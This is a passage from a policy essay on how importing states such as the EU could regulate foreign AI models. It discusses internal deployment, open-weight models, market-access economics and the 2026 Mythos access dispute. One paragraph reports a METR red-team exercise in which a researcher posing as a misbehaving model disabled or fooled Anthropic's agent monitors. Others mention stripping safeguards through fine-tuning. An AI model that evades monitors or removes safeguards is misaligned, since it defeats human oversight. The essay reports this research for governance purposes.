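Suppose a Californian company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot that it sells in France. The Commission could argue that the model was essential to the chatbot. The company could reply that its engineers would have written the code without it, only more slowly. The exception for people's rights might cover a model that broke into a European company's files and copied personal data. But the Californian company would say that it was only running a test, and that the guidelines concern deliberate use.

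*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns developers not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring such models under the act, and the objections to them.

One clause of that article covers foreign companies whose AI system's output is used in the EU. The law firm CMS finds it unclear whether the clause would cover a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack software there (*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*). The clause also refers to AI systems, so a company could argue that it doesn't trigger the separate duties for general-purpose models.

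Another argument depends on when the duties begin. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large initial training run and that the duties apply throughout. On this view, a company that plans to sell a model must already manage its risks while only staff can use it. The argument wouldn't cover a model the company never intends to sell.

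The research exemptions are the biggest obstacle, because a developer could describe almost any internal model as a research model. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

If the exemption for testing covered everything before release, a model that stayed in-house would always be exempt. Companies could then avoid the act by keeping their most dangerous models unreleased and using them heavily in-house. Lawmakers probably didn't want that, though a court might still read the text that way. CMS also notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company might therefore lose the exemption if a test reached real systems, but it would surely argue that an accident doesn't turn a sealed test into a real-world one.

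The Commission has a reasonable case for some internal models, especially those that help run a product on sale in the EU. Its case is much weaker for a pure research model, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

The Commission would also have to know enough about the model to ask the right questions. When Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model directly. The Decoder contrasts this with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and had already tested the model. Britain got access through expertise and good relations, but a company can't be forced to give access on those grounds.

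### A condition on the whole company

The best remedy is probably to make market access depend on the whole company's conduct, not only on the model it wants to sell. Shipping already does some of this, since a ship's risk profile includes the record of its company's other ships. A state could let a developer sell a chatbot only if inspectors may examine how it uses its unreleased models.

Evaluators have shown that such inspections are possible when companies agree. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, covering one month in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the AI agents they used internally. In a separate exercise (METR, 2026), a researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled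 or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

That exercise gave a much clearer answer than the attempt to measure the speed of Anthropic's research. Inspectors would probably do best with similarly narrow questions, such as whether a monitor works or who can copy a model.

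In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that the evaluator METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection seems right. A port officer, by contrast, doesn't need the captain's permission to return. A market access condition would address this problem, because a developer that shut out the evaluators would also lose the right to sell in that market.

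The lack of staff is harder to fix. METR's work from August to October took more than half a year of one person's time, mostly to answer one question about one company. The AI Office's small evaluation unit couldn't do that much work for every company it supervises. Close inspection would also expose the secrets that Trager and colleagues didn't want to cross borders.

A developer could also try to avoid the condition by splitting into two companies, one that does the research and one that sells the finished models, much as the *San Marco* belonged to a string of companies that each owned one ship. The condition would therefore have to cover companies under common ownership, and perhaps any company that supplies the seller with models. It would still not affect a laboratory that does no business in the importing state.

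### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is the easiest kind to inspect. A state can download the model and test it on its own computers for as long as it likes, without asking the developer, and can see how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. But if the state finds that the model is dangerous, it can't recall the copies that other people already have.

The best of these models are close behind the best closed ones. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts the lag at about six months. It also cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, in which the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3 per cent on the Arena Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. A state that keeps out a closed model because of its hacking skills may face a downloadable model with similar skills half a year later.

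Safeguards don't change this much, because users can remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can strip them out in minutes. Researchers have also removed the safeguards from a closed model whose developer let customers adapt it, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. A closed model's developer can stop offering that service, but nobody can stop a person from retraining a downloaded copy.

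The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that openly releases a very capable model therefore has the same duties as one that keeps its model closed. Someone who later removes the model's safeguards usually has none of a provider's duties, because those apply only to significant modifications, and removing safeguards takes very little computation.

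CEPS argues that the EU's rules already cover foreign developers, but that downloadable files can cross the border without being stopped. Italy's action against DeepSeek's app, for example, did not affect the company's open models.

### What hosts, app stores and businesses could do

CEPS proposes legal duties for the websites that distribute models, mainly Hugging Face and GitHub. Before these sites let Europeans download a very capable model, a state could require them to check that its developer has an EU representative and has filed a risk assessment. It could also require them to remove a model when a regulator orders it. App stores could do the same for apps built on the model.

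These duties would affect ordinary users most, since few people look beyond the main sites. They would do much less to stop a determined criminal, because copies spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks, often in countries that ignore removal orders. A check before publication could prevent the first copies from spreading, but a removal order a month later would come too late.

Businesses have more to lose because, as Gomes notes, the EU's revised product liability directive can make companies that deploy a modified model liable if it causes harm. A hospital or carmaker would have good reason to ask where a model came from and who had altered it. Liability won't deter criminals, and honest firms may not know which AI tools their staff use. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI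 tools.

The largest models need expensive chips that most users have to rent from cloud companies. A public study that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI uses. A state could also require cloud companies that do business there to refuse to run a banned model. But smaller versions of many open models run on an ordinary computer, where no cloud company could block them.

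Gomes doubts that restrictions alone will help, arguing that they push people towards unsupervised channels. They would also hurt countries without large data centres, which depend on open models for AI they can run themselves. Gomes prefers to build controls into the chips, which could record large training runs and limit unapproved ones. This might work better than trying to track model files, but it needs the cooperation of the few countries and companies that control chip production. It would also not affect chips already in use, and would raise hard questions about surveillance.

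Nobody can withdraw an open model once it has been released, so the most useful check comes before release. An importing state can require that check from a developer that wants to sell other products there, but it can't do much about a developer that gives its model away and wants nothing from that market.

### Models that people use over a network

Most people use a foreign model through a website or an app, and the law can treat this as a sale in the importing state. Freshfields lists access through an API, a cloud service or a web chatbot among the ways to place a model on the EU market, even when access is free. The state can then act against the provider as it would against any other seller.

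An importing state would find it hard to check a provider that says it doesn't serve that state. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the AI Act to exclude use in the EU from their contracts. A customer in Milan might still reach the model through a connection that makes them appear to be in New York. The provider would have made no obvious attempt to sell to Europeans, and Italian officials may never learn that anyone in Italy uses the model.

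States could require the companies that supply computing power to carry out checks. A cloud company with European customers might have to check which models it hosts, whether their developers meet the rules, and whether European users are getting around a block. Trager and colleagues' licensing scheme includes a similar requirement for data centres.

This would work best on developers that rent from large American cloud companies, since those companies do a lot of business in Europe. It would have little effect on a developer that has its own data centre or rents from a company with no foreign customers. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures reproduced by Gomes. Most importing states therefore have few such clusters at home and would have to put pressure on companies abroad.

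Cutting off chips has a similar limit, because most importing states don't make any. Even states that control chip exports can't stop all smuggling. American prosecutors broke up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

### Goods and services made with a model

A foreign model can also arrive inside another product. Weil explains that if a company builds the model into software it sells in the EU, the law can treat the model as placed on the market even though nobody sells it separately. A regulator can test that software and ask the seller which model it contains.

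A product that was designed with a model but doesn't contain one is much harder to control. Suppose an engineering firm in a third country uses an uncertified model to design a pump. A human could have designed an identical pump, so customs officers could take it apart without learning anything about the AI. Software is hardly easier to control, because several models and people may have written different parts of the same program.

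One remedy is to make suppliers keep provenance records showing which models they used and for what. Gomes also mentions model registries and watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output that identify its source. Watermarks and records help trace an output afterwards but don't prevent misuse. A watermark in text may not survive rewriting, and a supplier can leave a model out of the records.

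The importing state could at least punish a false record presented on its own territory, as a port state can punish a false oil record book. But port officers have trouble checking those books even with the ship in front of them, and a customs officer could usually compare the supplier's account only with the word of a former employee.

A company in an approved country could also train its model on an uncertified model's answers, then sell the result as its own. The new model could inherit the uncertified model's faults, and a regulator who tested it might find those faults without finding where they came from.

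For most goods, it would be simpler to test the product and ignore how the supplier designed it. A pump that meets the safety standard is safe enough no matter who designed it. Provenance records make more sense for products in which a hidden fault could do great harm and might escape testing, such as software that controls a power grid. Buyers of such products are often regulated companies that can demand the supplier's development records before signing a contract.

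## Who loses more when a market closes to an AI developer?

Being shut out of Europe would probably cost a large American AI developer more than meeting ordinary safety conditions there. That could change if the conditions delayed its new models, or if it could easily sell the same computing power elsewhere. A Chinese developer that earns nearly all its money at home has much less to lose, and a state project without customers has no sales to lose. Europeans also lose something when a model stays out of their market. In June 2026, the United States cut off their access to two leading models without consulting them.

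### What would exclusion cost an American developer?

Like the shipowner in the earlier calculation, a developer that cares only about money will meet a market's conditions if breaking them would cost more. Whether it would cost more depends heavily on how much of the developer's revenue comes from that market, and developers publish very little about this. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a news item on the company's IPO prospectus. That figure doesn't separate Europe from Japan or India, and neither OpenAI nor the main Chinese developers seem to have published a regional split.

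Suppose Europe provides half of Anthropic's foreign revenue, or a sixth of the total. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which comes to about $68 billion a year. The other numbers in this example are invented:

- Meeting Europe's conditions costs $500 million a year.
- A developer that ignores them has a 0.2 chance of losing the European market for a year.
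- Half of every dollar of lost sales would have been profit.

Losing Europe would cost the company about $5.7 billion in profit, so the expected loss from cheating is about $1.1 billion, and compliance pays. The break-even share is $500 million ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 × $68 billion), or about 7 per cent of revenue. As with ships, one different assumption can move it a long way:

| Change to the example | Break-even share |
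|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The developer also has to pay a fine of 3 per cent of its revenue | 1% |
| The chance of exclusion is only 0.05 | 29% |
| The developer earns back 80 per cent of the lost profit from other customers | 37% |
| Compliance delays new models and costs $3 billion a year | 44% |
| Revenue is $4.6 billion a year, as in 2025 | No share is enough |

The last row shows how much power other countries gained over Anthropic only because the company grew. The values in two other rows are above one-third. If foreign customers still provide about a third of Anthropic's revenue, even a coalition of every country except the United States couldn't make compliance profitable in those two cases.

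Whether a developer could earn back the lost profit depends on how scarce computing power is. Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute" (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). If other customers are waiting, the chips that served Europeans can soon serve Americans instead. Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity, since Sacra reports that the company used $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power in the third quarter.

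A glut of computing power would reverse this. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on equipment, computing power and leases over the coming decades. Almazora reports that Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of an earlier $518 billion total however much it uses. With such large fixed bills and idle chips, a developer would lose nearly a dollar of profit for every dollar of lost sales, and the break-even share would fall to about 4 per cent. Europe therefore has the least power over American developers when computing power is scarce, as it was in 2026.

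The cost of compliance matters just as much. Documents and a local representative are cheap for a company of this size, but other conditions could be very expensive. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Under the example's assumptions, if Europe required Anthropic to drop all such customers worldwide, the company would lose $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion of profit a year. The break-even share would then be 25 to 35 per cent.

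Conditions that slow research could hurt a developer even more, because competitors can use the time to catch up. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter rules in the West could let companies in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, according to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*. So the threat of exclusion may be enough to make a developer test its models and report incidents, but too weak to make it hold back its best model for six months.

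OpenAI has less revenue to lose. It expected annualised revenue of more than $40 billion, which would put the break-even share at about 12 per cent if its other figures were the same. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic account differently for some sales through cloud partners, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

A state can also put pressure on a developer through those partners. Distributors such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Eastmoney. These companies have large businesses of their own in Europe and would be unlikely to risk them to keep selling one banned model there.

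### Developers with less to lose

Suppose a Chinese developer earns $1 billion a year, 5 per cent of it in Europe. With the same profit margin and chance of exclusion, ignoring Europe's conditions costs it an expected $5 million a year, before any fine. Avoiding that loss might justify paying for a representative and some paperwork, but not for a serious testing programme.

The developer may earn even less abroad than the use of its models suggests. Sacra reports that American companies such as Fireworks run Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for their own customers. Moonshot could lose access to a country without losing much income, because many of the model's users there may be paying another company.

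A Chinese developer that wants to expand abroad would also consider the sales it hopes to make there. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy to get back into South Korea's app stores, even though it had a large home market. But that change was easy to make, and DeepSeek might have refused to redesign its model.

A state-backed project that builds AI for an army or an intelligence service needs no customers, so it would lose nothing by being shut out of a market. Port state control has a similar limit, because port officers can't inspect foreign warships. Other states could try to withhold chips or penalise other exports from the project's home country, as Trager and colleagues proposed for uncertified states. A private company that builds such a system and also sells a chatbot could still lose commercial sales, but its government might cover the loss.

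### Have strict rules kept models out of Europe?

Besides complying or cheating, a developer can release a model elsewhere and bring it to Europe later, or never. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, measures how often this happens. It covers 375 releases of language models by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026, compares their availability in the EU and UK with that in the United States, and uses public sources to look for the causes of delays.

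The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it probably loses little when a language model reaches Europe late.

Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus, then ranked as the strongest model available, in its web app. But software developers in Europe could use the model through the API from the same day as Americans. People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

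GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases, apparently treating the EU and the UK as separate cases. It tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or unsupported languages. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Products that handled images, sound or video had more trouble than text-only products. The EU and the UK have similar laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how the rules applied to language models.

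Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, points to the General Data Protection Regulation as the cause of these delays. The EU's newer AI Act doesn't seem to have caused any of them. But its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them, so it is too early to conclude that the act doesn't delay releases.

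Delays became rarer over time. From January to May 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies had built up their compliance departments and had more reason to sell widely, and that regulators had made the rules clearer.

These figures suggest that developers want European customers enough to put up with some inconvenient rules. They don't show whether any company made a model safer to sell it there. A European business that gets a model 71 days late may also lose ground to an American competitor. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take such delays into account when they design AI rules. That is reasonable advice, but a delay may be worthwhile if officials need ten weeks to test a dangerous model.

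### How Europe waited for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at hacking that it threatened cybersecurity worldwide. The company withheld it from open sale and gave a preview to a small group of mostly American companies so that they could repair their software first. Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase were among them (Schaefer 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). European banks, many of which run on old software, couldn't test their defences with it.

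The Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access, but by 11 May, after four or five meetings, it still had none. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, told the Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction once the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission's spokesman said the EU would then make sure it got access, if necessary.

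OpenAI, by contrast, offered its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said that AI labs shouldn't be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer also made commercial sense, since it won OpenAI some goodwill from a future regulator while officials were losing patience with its rival.

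Anthropic may not have been free to do the same, because the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggests another reason. Anthropic may have wanted to use only the best outside testers and limit the risk of leaks, and the AI Office, unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, had no track record. By early June, Anthropic was about to give ENISA access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by iAfrica.

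Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest model with extra safeguards, to the public. Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026).

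Anthropic disabled both models that same evening, for Americans as well as foreigners. It said it did so to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality overnight. CEPS reports that the government's reason was a claimed jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The government hadn't published the order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, so outsiders had difficulty judging its legal basis.

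The department later let some trusted partners use the models again. It ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had evaluated the risk of diversion, the export-control term for a product ending up with the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

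### What the dispute says about Europe's position

The American order had much the same effect as detaining a ship. It immediately stopped a product everywhere, and the company couldn't sell it again until officials were satisfied. But no importing state has done this to an AI model. The order came from Anthropic's home state, the equivalent of a flag state, and the stated concern was foreign access rather than the safety of European users.

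A home state can therefore stop a developer from supplying a foreign market, even if buyers there want the product. GovAI thinks American security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does. A threat to exclude a product works only if the seller wants to enter the market. Such a threat was useless against Anthropic in the spring of 2026, because the company wasn't trying to sell Mythos widely in Europe and the Commission wanted Mythos more than Anthropic wanted to provide it.

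One episode can't settle how much power Europe has, though. The AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time, and by September ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The American order also hurt the United States, since it cut off American customers and damaged an American company's reputation as a reliable supplier. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that this could happen again, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. The same warning gives foreign banks a good reason to keep a second supplier.

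### Why buyers may still have power

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish developer states, where companies build the leading models, from deployer states, where businesses adapt and use those models. They argue that deployer states have more power than they seem to. A hospital or software firm that builds on a foreign model is usually under its own government's jurisdiction, so that government can regulate how it uses the model without help from abroad. Such firms also have reasons to support regulation, since they don't want competitors to undercut them by ignoring the rules and would like the developer to share the liability if something goes wrong.

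Regulating the developers themselves is harder, as Hacker and colleagues concede. They think only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce their digital laws abroad. They advise the others to form coalitions and work through international standards bodies, where each country's national body usually has one vote. The EU can then make those standards a practical condition of selling in its market, because under the AI Act, companies that follow recognised standards are presumed to comply with the law. A small country could therefore help write rules it could never impose alone, though its vote won't help if nobody checks whether developers follow the standards.

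The EU may also change models sold elsewhere without excluding anyone, if developers don't want to pay for a separate European version. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should be strong for safety training, which a developer builds into the model for all its users, and weaker for rules on particular features, because a developer can switch a feature off for users in Europe.

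Competition between developers helps buyers too. Sacra notes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. If one developer refuses Europe's conditions and its rivals accept them, European firms can easily switch, and the developer loses those customers. OpenAI's offer in May worked partly this way, since the Commission could point to a competitor willing to cooperate.

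### Dependence and retaliation

That advantage disappears if all the leading developers leave together or Washington stops them all from selling. Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, lags far behind the American companies, according to Schaefer. So if a single American developer leaves Europe, it probably loses more than its customers do, but if all of them leave, Europe probably loses more. CEPS argues that the EU isn't shaping AI development if it has to wait for a private American company's permission to examine a threat, and that the United States can cut off that access overnight.

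Retaliation could also cost Europe far more than its trade in AI. In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December, after the EU fined X, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the possible targets. The Commission therefore has to consider how banning an American model might harm exporters that have nothing to do with AI. A developer that expects its government to protect it will think exclusion less likely, which in the example above can raise the break-even share from 7 to 29 per cent.

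In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or APIs, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Most foreign users of Chinese models would probably notice little at first. The controls could matter more if a Chinese company wanted to install a powerful new model in a foreign customer's data centre.

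The US and Chinese governments could also split the market between them. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the US may restrict sales to customers linked to China, and that China may respond by limiting access to American models. If that happened, China could no longer use market access to influence American developers, because they would have no Chinese sales to lose.

### Why port states had an easier task

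In shipping, the buyers had most of the power. Europe, the United States and Japan had the ports that shipowners needed, while many of the laxest registers belonged to small states. If Antwerp bans a substandard freighter flying Cameroon's flag, Cameroon can't do much to punish Belgium. Panama's register is more important, but even Panama can't deprive European ports of ships, because owners can move to another register in days.

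The home states of most leading AI developers, the United States and China, are also large markets. They can retaliate in ways that Panama can't, and a developer can't escape its home government just by registering in another country. Shipping has a powerful flag state too, now that Russia protects the tankers on its register.

The United States also has more commercial power over Anthropic than all other countries combined, because about two-thirds of the company's 2025 revenue came from there. In shipping terms, the most important port and the flag state are the same country. If the US government set strict conditions for selling models to Americans, nearly every American developer would have to meet them, and foreign buyers would get safer models without their governments having to threaten to close their markets. Otherwise, other countries can only threaten the remaining third of Anthropic's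 revenue.
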